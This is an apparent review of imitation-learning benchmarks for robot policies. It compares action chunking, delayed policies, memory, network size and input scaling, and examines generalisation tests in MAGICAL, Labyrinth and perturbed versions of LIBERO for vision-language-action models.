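| Robomimic Square | 69 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28 | 75 | 52 | 72 |

The delayed policies rule out two common explanations of why chunks work: that they keep the robot's movements consistent from step to step, and that they reduce the number of decisions that can go wrong. A delayed policy does neither, since it chooses a new action at every step, but it matched chunks on LIBERO. Delayed policies and chunks both use older observations, which help the policy reproduce human habits such as the pause at the drawer and contain less accumulated error.

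On robomimic, a fixed delay closed only part of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose separate errors partly cancel. During training, the policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and a random delay uses all of these predictions in turn. The random delay raised success on Tool Hang from 52% to 72%, close to the 75% with chunks. The ensemble explanation is incomplete, because averaging the predictions at each step should also cancel errors, yet it reached only 42% on the same task, less than a single fixed delay.

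Combining several separately trained networks worked better than any policy in the table. On Transport, it raised success from 13% to 42% without new demonstrations or a new learning method. Lazzati and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. Single-step policies did poorly there too, and random delays did as well as chunks or better.

Park and Levine repeated the comparison in OCBench, where a randomly delayed policy again did well, but not as well as chunks. They infer from this that compounding error isn't the whole explanation, because the delayed policy still makes a decision at every step. This inference is weak if Lazzati and colleagues are right that the delay itself reduces compounding error.

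In a second, more informative OCBench experiment, Park and Levine had the script draw up a new random plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on what it had done before. With these recordings, the gap between single-step policies and chunks shrank but didn't disappear. Dependence on the past therefore explains part of the gap, and compounding error may explain the rest. Lazzati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that, across the LIBERO-90 tasks, the benefit of chunks had little correlation with how strongly the human demonstrators' actions depended on the past.

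The right chunk length also depends on how often the robot acts. OCBench runs at 50 steps per second, so a chunk of 25 steps lasts half a second. Lazzati and colleagues worked at 15 to 20 steps per second. They found that delayed policies no longer matched chunks at 50 to 60 steps per second, though success improved a lot when they treated each group of five actions as one. They cite evidence that people adjust their movements only about two to ten times per second, so neighbouring actions in a fast recording belong to the same human decision. Some of the near-total failure of single-step policies in OCBench may come from its high control rate.

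### Giving the policy its history

Park and Levine gave policies the last 24 states as well as the current one, which is the obvious remedy if actions depend on the past. These policies fitted the data better, with a lower flow loss and a lower action distance, but they could do worse at the tasks.

Lazzati and colleagues had also found that policies given a history usually perform very poorly, and they suspected a lack of data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a few dozen demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But in OCBench the problem persisted with unlimited data, which suggests that a lack of data isn't the full explanation. Park and Levine offer two other explanations, without settling which is right. The policy may learn to repeat its previous action, the copying that de Haan and colleagues attributed to causal confusion, or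 a larger input may give the policy more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

Robomimic appears to contradict all this, since memory was its most successful ingredient. But the two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. For example, Robomimic used a recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a limited internal state, while OCBench supplied the past states directly. These differences make it hard to predict whether memory will help on a new task, so a researcher who wants a strong baseline has to try the policy with and without memory.

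### Networks of half a billion parameters

Researchers typically use networks with about half a million parameters for older synthetic benchmarks. On OCBench, success kept improving as networks grew to about half a billion parameters, a thousand times as many. The policies in this test received exact positions and had only one task to learn, so they did not need any of this capacity to recognise objects or understand instructions.

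Large networks may be needed to fit human-like behaviour because it is complex, especially if a close fit helps. Another possible reason is that flow matching makes the problem harder than necessary. To test the second explanation, Park and Levine used a different kind of cloned policy, which compresses each chunk into four symbols and predicts them one at a time. Small networks did better with symbols than with flow matching, but success still rose with network size, so flow matching can explain only part of the need for large networks.

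In robomimic, where the policies were trained on at most 300 demonstrations, Mandlekar and colleagues found that enlarging one part of the recurrent policy lowered success on every task they tried, and so did shrinking its memory. The best size depends on the data and on which part of the network grows.

Differences between networks have also distorted comparisons among cloning methods. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, suspected that better networks explained why many researchers believed flow matching and similar generative methods beat plain regression, which predicts one action and minimises its squared distance from the recorded one. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, including robomimic and LIBERO tasks, and gave regression the same networks with the noise and time inputs set to zero. Flow matching led by more than 5% on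 only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision. The choice of network and the chunk length mattered more than the choice between flow matching and regression.

The usual argument for generative methods is that people solve a task in different ways. If half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained by regression predicts the average and drives into the obstacle. Pan and colleagues tested whether their trained flow policies were choosing between such alternatives by replacing each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on a task with a T-shaped block that the robot can push from either side, and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang, so the policies evidently weren't choosing between distinct alternatives. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of generative methods to computing the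 action in several steps, each with its own training target, and adding noise during training. A policy with two such steps performed about as well as flow matching.

In Robomimic, by contrast, success on Transport with recordings from several people dropped by 58% when Mandlekar and colleagues replaced a policy that could represent several alternative actions with one that predicted a single action. Their policies predicted one step at a time, and at a single step "wait" and "pull" can both be right. A chunk of actions can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows, which may be why representing alternatives makes less difference in the newer policies.

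### The same inputs on a different scale

Park and Levine also trained policies, again with unlimited data, on four versions of the inputs that held identical information and differed only in scale. In the first, they set the scale of each input by hand. In the second, they gave all inputs the same range. In the other two, they did the same and then multiplied the position coordinates by 0.1 or by 10. Training and validation measures were almost indistinguishable across the four versions, but success rates differed substantially.

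The scale of an input matters because a network adjusts its weights in small steps. If an input is ten times larger, the same change to its weight moves the output ten times as far, so training tends to find patterns in that input first. Several patterns can fit the recordings equally well but lead to different actions in a new situation. A policy that relies on the block's position relative to the gripper will probably cope with a new block position better than one that relies on the robot's joint angles.

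The scripts let Park and Levine check this. On one of the Hanoi tasks, they had the script replan from each state that a policy reached, and measured how far the policy's action was from the script's. This distance tracked success better than the distance on held-out recordings did. Spencer and colleagues had called for benchmarks to include this kind of measure. Human recordings can't provide it unless someone is available to label new states. The measure is imperfect, because a policy's action can differ from the script's and still be right. Park and Levine are more confident in this explanation than in their explanations of their other findings.

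Policies trained on human data are similarly sensitive to their inputs. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the speed of the gripper, or the positions and speeds of the joints, to inputs that already contained exact object positions, success fell by 49% to 88%. They suspect that the policies overfitted to unnecessary information. The gripper's speed also reveals the previous action fairly directly, so copying that action may have contributed. With camera images, the same additions reduced success by only 2% to 29%. Policies also did worse when trained without small random shifts of the camera images, much like those Pomerleau used. Success fell by 47% on Square and 35% on Transport, and on the real robot it dropped from 73% to 27% in the Can task.

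### What a fair comparison has to report

On LIBERO-10, single-step cloning reached a 20% success rate, while cloning with action chunks reached 89% on the same demonstrations. If a paper reported only the single-step baseline, a new method with a 60% success rate would look like a large advance over cloning, even though it is clearly worse than cloning with action chunks.

No standard cloned policy would solve this, because the best version changes from task to task. Park and Levine ran three with default settings. When the task was to move one disk of the Tower of Hanoi, the regression policy succeeded in 56% of episodes, the flow-matching policy in 41% and the policy that predicts symbols in 84%. With three disks, the figures were 18%, 4% and 1%. The choice to train all three only on successful demonstrations also matters. In a puzzle with nine buttons, the script that produced the demonstrations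 solved 11% of episodes, but the regression policy solved 21%, probably because it wasn't trained on most of the script's errors.

A paper that uses cloning as a baseline should therefore state:

- the chunk length, how many actions the robot carries out before it looks again, and how many steps it takes per second
- the type and size of the network, whether a larger one was tried, and whether the rival method used the same one
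- the rule that picked the final policy, and whether the reported score comes from new episodes or from those used to pick it
- which inputs the policy received, how they were scaled, whether they included past observations, and whether training shifted the images
- who or what produced the demonstrations, how many there were, and whether failures were removed
- how many settings were tried for each method, how many training runs stand behind each score, and how much those runs differed

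The rule for picking the final policy is the easiest of these to get wrong. Stopping at the lowest validation loss can make cloning look far weaker than it is, while reporting the best of many tests inflates any method's score. To compare the three cloned policies, Park and Levine fixed the length of training in advance and averaged the last five evaluations, each with 500 episodes. This avoids both problems but takes 2,500 test episodes per training run, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

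## MAGICAL and Labyrinth, which test situations never demonstrated

Most imitation benchmarks, such as the Gym tasks, test a policy in the setting where the expert recorded the demonstrations, so it can score well without learning the purpose of the expert's movements. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, show that reproducing recorded actions can be enough. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They recorded one episode with a return of −106 and replayed its actions in 100 new episodes, regardless of where the car was. The replays averaged −105, which is better than the −110 needed for the task to count as solved. On Hopper, they looked up the most similar recorded state at every step and carried out the expert's action from that state. This scored 3,530 points, compared with 3,536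 for the expert.

These tasks also leave little to infer about the demonstrator's goal. As Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) note in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, most of the Gym robots only have to run forward. MAGICAL, like Gavenski and Rodrigues's Labyrinth, tests policies in situations that no demonstration covers.

### How MAGICAL works

In MAGICAL, a small robot with a gripper moves around a flat, square workspace. It can push blocks, which come in four shapes and four colours, and drive over coloured rectangles called goal regions. The policy receives the last four images, covering about half a second, and selects one of 18 movements eight times per second.

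MAGICAL has eight tasks. In MoveToCorner, the robot pushes a block to the opposite corner, and in MoveToRegion, it drives into a goal region. In MatchRegions, it pushes all blocks of the region's colour into the region. In MakeLine, it lines up all the blocks. In FindDupe, it finds a copy of the block already in the region, and in FixColour, it removes the one block whose colour differs from its region's. In ClusterColour and ClusterShape, it sorts a jumble of blocks.

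Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task themselves, all from a single starting arrangement, and used ten of them in each training run. They then tested the policies in that arrangement and in up to seven test variants:

- Jitter shifts and turns the robot and the objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places everything at random and changes the size of the goal regions.
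- Colour reassigns the colours.
- Shape reassigns the shapes of the blocks.
- Dynamics slightly changes the friction and the strength of the robot's motors.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, together with their shapes, colours and positions.
- All combines every change that suits the task.

Scores run from 0, for a robot that does nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstrator. They depend only on the final arrangement, so a policy can score 1 by a route that no demonstrator took. Each task has a fixed episode length, between 5 and 40 seconds, because early termination could reveal the goal, as it does on Hopper.

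### One task through its variants

In MatchRegions, the score is

$$S = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|T|} \times \left(1 - \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}\right)$$

where T is the set of blocks that match the region's colour, D is the set of other blocks, and R is the set of blocks inside the region at the end. If the robot brings in two of three matching blocks and one wrong block, it scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44.

The table gives the scores of cloning and of GAIL, the adversarial method, which also practised for a million steps.

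| Variant | What a low score would suggest | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated arrangement | The policy can't do the task at all | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Jitter | It has memorised a sequence of movements | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Layout | It has learned a route instead of looking for the blocks | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Colour | It doesn't compare the blocks with the region | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Shape | It relies on shape, which is irrelevant here | 0.69 | 0.93 |
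| Dynamics | It can't adjust when a movement goes further than expected | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CountPlus | It can't handle a different number of blocks, or new positions | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| All | Any of the above | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Both policies cope with new shapes, altered friction and small shifts in position, but fail almost completely when the objects are placed elsewhere. The low CountPlus scores add little information, because that variant also moves the blocks.

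A policy can get a middling Colour score without understanding the role of colour at all. Suppose it always pushes the same two blocks that the demonstrators pushed, whatever their colour. If only one of them matches the region and one other matching block stays outside, the score is 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25.

### Average scores for cloning and the adversarial methods

The next table averages scores over all tasks that have the variant, with five training runs per task. By default, the image is centred on the robot and training uses data augmentation (small random changes to the images). The second adversarial method is a version of GAIL that uses a different measure of the difference between learner and expert.

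| Method | Demonstrated | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cloning, no augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Cloning, all tasks together | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Cloning, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
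| GAIL, all tasks together | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Second adversarial method | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

GAIL beats cloning on six of the eight tasks in the demonstrated arrangement, losing on MakeLine and ClusterColour. When the colours change, cloning beats GAIL on six tasks, most clearly on FindDupe, where it scores 0.60 to GAIL's 0.23. Cloning also matches or beats the second adversarial method in every column. A training run took 32 minutes on average for cloning and ten hours for GAIL.

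At first, the policies trained by cloning got stuck in states where the demonstrators had most often done nothing, so Toyer and colleagues deleted every recorded step without a movement. Skipping this filtering would have weakened the reported baseline.

The averages include two tasks that no method learned properly. In the demonstrated arrangement, cloning scored 0.16 on ClusterColour and 0.35 on ClusterShape, and GAIL scored 0.12 and 0.44. Toyer and colleagues had wanted existing methods to be able to solve every demonstrated arrangement, so that low scores on the variants would point to poor generalisation. Low scores on the clustering variants can't be read that way, because the methods also did poorly on the demonstrated arrangement.

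### Augmentation, shared training and viewpoint

The augmentation shifts each image by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, adds noise and slightly changes the colours. It raised cloning's average Jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56 but barely changed the Layout score. Almost all the benefit came from the shifts and rotations, which resemble the sideways shifts that Pomerleau used for ALVINN. These changes teach a policy to handle small displacements, but not to search for a block on the other side of the workspace.

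The colour augmentation did little to help policies transfer to new colours. They still froze or moved the wrong way when an object had a new colour. The augmentation rotated colours by at most 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees on the colour circle, which is far too little to turn a red block green.

Training one network on all eight tasks lowered cloning's Colour score from 0.60 to 0.31 on FindDupe and from 0.96 to 0.73 on MoveToCorner, although the extra tasks might have shown the network that colours vary. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell the tasks apart. Shared training did raise cloning's score on FixColour, from 0.62 to 0.76 in the demonstrated arrangement.

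Viewpoint mattered most on MoveToRegion. With the robot-centred view, policies tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which also works when the region is in a new place. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, they often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner. GAIL's Layout score was 0.71 with the robot-centred view and 0.08 with the fixed one.

On the same task, however, GAIL's Colour score was 0.40 with the robot-centred view and 0.95 with the fixed one. Given the 0.08 on Layout, the policy probably drives to the same place whatever is there, rather than having learned that the region's colour doesn't matter. GAIL also scored 0.97 on FixColour when the shapes changed, but Toyer and colleagues saw policies drive the same forward arc wherever the robot started. A high score on one variant is therefore evidence of understanding only if the policy also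 passes the variants that a memorised movement would fail.

Scores from changing one factor at a time can also be used to predict what happens when several change together. On MoveToRegion, cloning scores 0.48 on Layout, 0.60 on Colour and 0.28 on All, close to the 0.29 (0.48 × 0.60) expected if the two changes caused failures independently. On most of the other tasks, Layout alone brings the score so close to zero that the combined variant adds no information.

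### Labyrinth

MAGICAL demonstrates each task in one arrangement, while Labyrinth has up to 100 mazes for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Labyrinth's software checks that no maze appears twice. The policy sees a picture of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right. Because the maze is a small grid, a solver can compute the best action in every position, which is practically impossible for Hopper or an Atari game. Optional versions hide distant parts of the maze, add a key and a door, or add ice that breaks under the agent.

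In the standard datasets, the agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top right, and the demonstrations follow the shortest path. Gavenski and Rodrigues compared cloning with five other methods. BCO and IUPE learn from images without recorded actions, and SQIL is based on reinforcement learning. Methods that interact with the environment during training could do so only in the training mazes. The table gives percentage success rates for mazes of 5 by 5 tiles.

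| Test | Cloning | DAgger | GAIL | BCO | SQIL | IUPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 37 | 57 | 61 | 70 | 4 | 75 |
| Validation mazes | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Test mazes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Same walls, new start | 40 | 62 | 68 | 73 | 9 | 80 |
| Same walls, new start and goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DAgger helps in the training mazes but not in new ones, because the expert's extra labels only show how to recover from wrong turns in mazes the agent trained on.

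However, these numbers aren't enough to judge cloning, because the policy solved only 37% of its training mazes and so had not finished learning them. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained the same cloned network for 10,000 passes over the data instead of 1,000, it solved every training maze and 34% of the test mazes. With a larger image network, ResNet-18, cloning solved every training maze and 53% of the test mazes. That test score is ten times the best in the table, although the other methods might also have improved with the same changes.

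Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even this policy hasn't learned to navigate, which may be too harsh. The shortest path from corner to corner has at least eight moves. If one wrong move ruins the episode and errors are independent, a policy that chooses correctly 61% of the time finishes about 2% of eight-move mazes (0.61⁸). At 92%, it finishes about half. Because the best actions are known, one could measure accuracy per move directly, which would show how much a policy has learned more clearly than the success rate does.

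On the smaller 4 by 4 mazes, by contrast, cloning solved 34% of the training mazes and 37% of the test mazes, so its problem was learning the training mazes rather than generalising to new ones. IUPE solved 50% of the training mazes and 68% of the test mazes, which suggests that the test mazes were somewhat easier. On the 3 by 3 mazes, cloning had the best test score of the six methods, at 66%.

### When the demonstrations don't settle the goal

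On the 5 by 5 mazes, every method scored 0% when both the start and the goal moved, even though the walls were familiar. On the smaller mazes, success rates in this test ranged from 3% to 31%. Gavenski and Rodrigues interpret the failures as an inability to reason about goals. But the goal was at the top right in all the demonstrations, so "go to the goal tile" and "go to the top right corner" fit them equally well. A policy that learned the second rule perfectly would usually fail this test, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

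This is a general problem for learning from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards for robots, notes that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. The designers of a benchmark that tests new situations therefore have to show that the demonstrations contain enough information to act correctly in those situations. Otherwise, the benchmark penalises a learner for interpreting the demonstrations differently from the designers.

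Toyer and colleagues deal with this by using human judgement as the standard. They chose the demonstrated arrangements so that a person who watched a few demonstrations could infer the goal well enough to solve the variants, and they left out variants where a person would have to guess. MoveToCorner has no Layout variant, for example, because if the block started elsewhere, nobody could tell whether to push it to the top left or to the opposite corner. Toyer and colleagues expect learners to need information beyond the demonstrations of a single task, such as experience with related tasks.

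This answer is reasonable, but it rests on the designers' judgement, since they report no test with people new to the tasks. People also already know a lot about objects and goals, whereas these networks had no prior knowledge and saw ten demonstrations. Toyer and colleagues cite a finding that 14-month-old infants can imitate what they saw done with an object even when its colour or shape changes. This shows what prior knowledge makes possible, but it doesn't show that the recordings alone determine the goal.

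The answer is more convincing for some variants than for others. No sensible goal changes when objects move by a few per cent, so a failure on Jitter is a failure of learning. Colour is harder to judge because the MatchRegions demonstrations contain a single region of one colour. If that region is red, the demonstrations fit both "push in the blocks that match the region" and "push in the red blocks". Nothing in the recorded actions favours the first rule, though people may find it more natural.

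Other researchers try to supply the missing information. *Masked IRL* combines demonstrations with a spoken or written instruction. A language model identifies the parts of the scene that the instruction concerns, and training penalises a reward that changes with the other parts. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot ask for help. Their method assumes that features people care about vary little across demonstrations, while features the demonstrations leave open vary widely. The robot names the uncertain features and asks for demonstrations that address them. These requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random ones. The method probably needs demonstrations from several arrangements, because in MAGICAL even an irrelevant colour never varies within a task.

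### Demonstrations that generalise better

People can also demonstrate in a way that suits new situations. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the scene from the demonstrator but not from the policy that learned from the recordings. They used a maze game from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. Ordinary players saw the whole maze and went straight to the goal in about 29 steps. "Blindfolded" players saw only their immediate surroundings, so they had to explore and took about 52 steps.

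Policies cloned from blindfolded players did about as well on the training levels as those cloned from ordinary players. On new levels, their scores rose as training went on, while the scores of policies cloned from ordinary players fell slightly. The blindfolded players' longer recordings don't explain the difference, because policies still overfitted when Zisselman and colleagues gave them enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps.

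They then repeated the experiment with a real robot arm that inserts pegs into holes of the same shape. The demonstrators saw either the hole or an image with the hole's shape masked. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained on two shapes, with 24 attempts per shape.

| Demonstrator's view | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
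| Full | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
| Hole masked | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

A demonstrator who can't see the hole has to feel for the right angle, and this search works for any shape. Cloning copies the search too, provided the policy has a memory of what it has already tried. The policy also improved on the trained shapes, so part of the gain comes from handling ordinary errors better.

Zisselman and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the cloned policy falls short of the best policy. The part due to new tasks grows with

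$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where I is the amount of task-specific information that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Cutting that information to a quarter halves this term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, which fits the maze game but not the robot arm. There is also a limit to how much a demonstrator can do without. When heavy noise covered the images, the people themselves succeeded in only 58% of attempts, and most of the policy's gain disappeared.

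### Whether small worlds predict real ones

The peg experiment is encouraging for simple benchmarks, because a change that helped in a maze game also helped on a real robot. Results from a second real robot support the idea that demonstrations have to include more than the ideal route. *Toward Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a soft robot that moves through mazes shaped like blood vessels. The robot reached its target in 15 of 18 trials in mazes with new shapes, but in only 4 of 18 when training left out demonstrations of recovering from mistakes.

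These results show that the same remedies can work in both settings, but they don't show that a score in one predicts a score in the other. MAGICAL's policies were small networks that learned everything from ten demonstrations. Their failures are little evidence of how robot models trained on thousands of hours of recordings would do, so those models need their own tests with changed scenes. A small world is more useful for finding out why a policy fails, because its designer can change one thing at a time.

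Later work on MAGICAL brought only modest gains. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) tested five ways of training the image-processing part of the network before cloning. On MatchRegions, none of them beat cloning with augmentation, which scored 0.43. The best improved the score from 0.78 to 0.84 on MoveToCorner and from 0.74 to 0.83 on MoveToRegion. But cloning without augmentation already scored 0.81 on MoveToRegion, so most of the gain there only reversed the harm done by augmentation. GAIL with augmentation scored about the same as cloning on two of the three tasks, but only 0.49 on MoveToCorner.

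Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because pretraining tends to capture the most visible differences between images, which matter more for recognising a bird or a plane than for steering. In MAGICAL, a turn of a few degrees can change the right action from steering left to steering right, although the image looks almost the same.

Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, who created Labyrinth, did not use its mazes for the main results of their next method. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) tests the method on Hopper and four other simulated control tasks, with 10,000 starting states that had not appeared in training. The method slightly outscored the expert on four of the five tasks and equalled it on the fifth, and the researchers take its low variation between episodes as a sign of better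 generalisation. But a new starting state can be almost identical to a recorded one, as on Hopper. The researchers had a practical reason to return to these tasks, since Labyrinth allows only discrete actions and three of the methods they compared against are suited only to continuous ones.

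## LIBERO and the robot tests that change the scene

The leading robot models of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and output movements for a robot arm. Most start from a network already trained on internet images and text, then learn to control a robot mainly by behavioural cloning. OpenVLA, for example, learned from more than 900,000 demonstrations, according to *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026). Since cloning is now the main method, a benchmark for these models has to distinguish between cloned policies.

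### LIBERO and its ceiling

Papers on these models nearly always report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. LIBERO was designed for studying robots that keep learning new tasks, but papers now usually test on only 40 of its 130 tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial tasks, the robot must identify a bowl by its position, and in the Object tasks, it must put a named item in a basket. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and the Long tasks combine several steps. An episode succeeds if the scene meets the goal condition before time runs out, and there is no partial credit.

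A standard evaluation runs 50 episodes on each of the 40 tasks, or 2,000 per model, as in *DeepInsight II* (2026). Some researchers filter the human demonstrations before training. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) trains on 1,693 demonstrations across all 40 tasks.

Recent scores are close to the maximum. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% for its own model and gives 98.6% as the best published result. The difference is 8 episodes in 2,000, and two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance. Selection also inflates some scores. *MemoryVLA* (2025), for example, tested its policy after every 1,000 training steps and reported the best result.

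A policy can even score near the maximum without general ability. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a test policy that treats each instruction only as a label. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four suites, including Spatial, where it scored 99.0%. The researchers did, however, tune it separately for each suite and keep the best of several versions. They point out that a capable policy would score just as high, so the result doesn't prove that the leading models lack ability.

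Such a policy can succeed because the test scenes hardly differ from the demonstrations. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured where the target object starts in the Object suite. In six of the ten tasks, it is in the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. All these positions are within 5 mm of positions in the demonstrations. LIBERO has the same flaw as Hopper, where a new episode almost repeats a recorded one.

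### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

MAGICAL had tested small networks on changed versions of each task. Two groups did the same for LIBERO in October 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal or the background. The researchers tested OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5, all of which had scored above 90% on the original tasks. Moving the objects or changing the goal reduced success to zero or nearly zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of LIBERO-Goal episodes with moved objects. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle had stood.

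*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors and contains 10,030 modified tasks. The table gives percentage success rates from its first analysis, which changed one factor at a time. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
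| None | 97 | 95 | 94 | 86 |
| Camera position | 60 | 17 | 16 | 66 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37 | 44 | 7 | 25 |
| Wording of the instruction | 82 | 73 | 61 | 63 |
| Lighting | 86 | 68 | 80 | 73 |
| Background | 92 | 93 | 79 | 68 |
| Image noise | 77 | 51 | 79 | 76 |
| Object layout | 77 | 72 | 70 | 70 |

Changing the camera position or the arm's starting pose lowers success the most. A camera on the wrist helps because its view of the gripper stays the same when the main camera moves. The layout row combines adding objects to the table, which did little harm to several models, with moving the target, which lowered success sharply.

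Adding reinforcement learning in the simulator didn't fix this weakness. RIPT-VLA, which was trained this way, succeeded in 68.4% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

A robot may fail with a moved object because the new position makes the task impossible. Ide and colleagues moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and, to avoid such cases, kept only the positions where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. They also varied how many actions the robot carries out before it looks again. The default is 30 for X-VLA and 50 for the other models in the table. The table gives success rates in per cent, and SmolVLA-LP is SmolVLA trained further on LIBERO-Plus data.

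| Model | Original positions, default | Moved target, default | Original positions, 10 actions | Moved target, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71 | 9 | 87 | 13 |
| π0.5 | 86 | 40 | 98 | 90 |
| SmolVLA | 75 | 13 | 94 | 37 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87 | 16 | 99 | 61 |
| X-VLA | 99 | 22 | 98 | 22 |

When run ten actions at a time, X-VLA and π0.5 tie on the original test but score 67 points apart when the target is moved. The scores with moved targets separate all ten possible pairs of models, compared with only five for the original scores.

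These results also qualify the conclusion of Zhou, Xu and colleagues that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised movements. That description fits X-VLA, but π0.5 more than doubles its success with moved targets when it gets new camera images more often, without retraining, so part of its failure came from how the researchers ran it. A high LIBERO score is good evidence that a policy can do the task from the demonstrated positions, but it doesn't show whether the policy can find the object anywhere else.

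### Whether the robot follows the instruction

Some models barely use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object. Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw much the same movement when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

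Ide and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the Goal suite, where they replaced each episode's instruction with that of another Goal task. Every model they tested completed the newly requested task in at least 76% of episodes and never completed the original one.

The demonstrations probably explain this difference. If a scene appears with only one task, a policy can infer the task from the images alone and reach a low cloning loss without using the instruction. The ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. The policy then has to connect the instruction to the actions, although it may only learn to recognise ten fixed sentences.

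*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how far that learning extends. It uses 4,092 paraphrases of the Goal instructions and leaves everything else unchanged. Some replace the verb or the object's name, and others turn the command into a request or a hint, such as "The stove is still off". The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the seven models tested.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases |
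|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |

Renaming objects lowered success the most. When an instruction used a new name for an object, such as "range" for the stove, success was 20 to 51 points lower than when it kept the original name. To find out why, Kim and colleagues compared the arm's path in each failure with the average successful path. In 80% to 96% of failures, the path was further from this average than in any successful episode, which suggests that the robot was attempting the wrong task. The models therefore do respond to language, but they depend heavily on the exact names in their training data, where each object usually has only one.

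Ide and colleagues found that the LIBERO-Plus software appended settings for the camera and starting state to 85% of the instructions, so a sentence about soup might end in a string of numbers. Removing this text raised SmolVLA-LP's success on the Object tasks from 7% to 59%, while eight of the ten models changed by at most about 8 points. π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points on these tasks with the stray text but trailed it by 12.4 points once the text was removed. A researcher who read the original scores as a measure of visual robustness would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

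### Training for the changed tests

Once a perturbed benchmark is public, researchers can add the same changes to their training data. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) does this openly, replacing 40 training instructions with 800 paraphrases because LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions. This may make the model more useful, but its score on reworded instructions no longer measures how it handles a kind of change that was absent from its training data.

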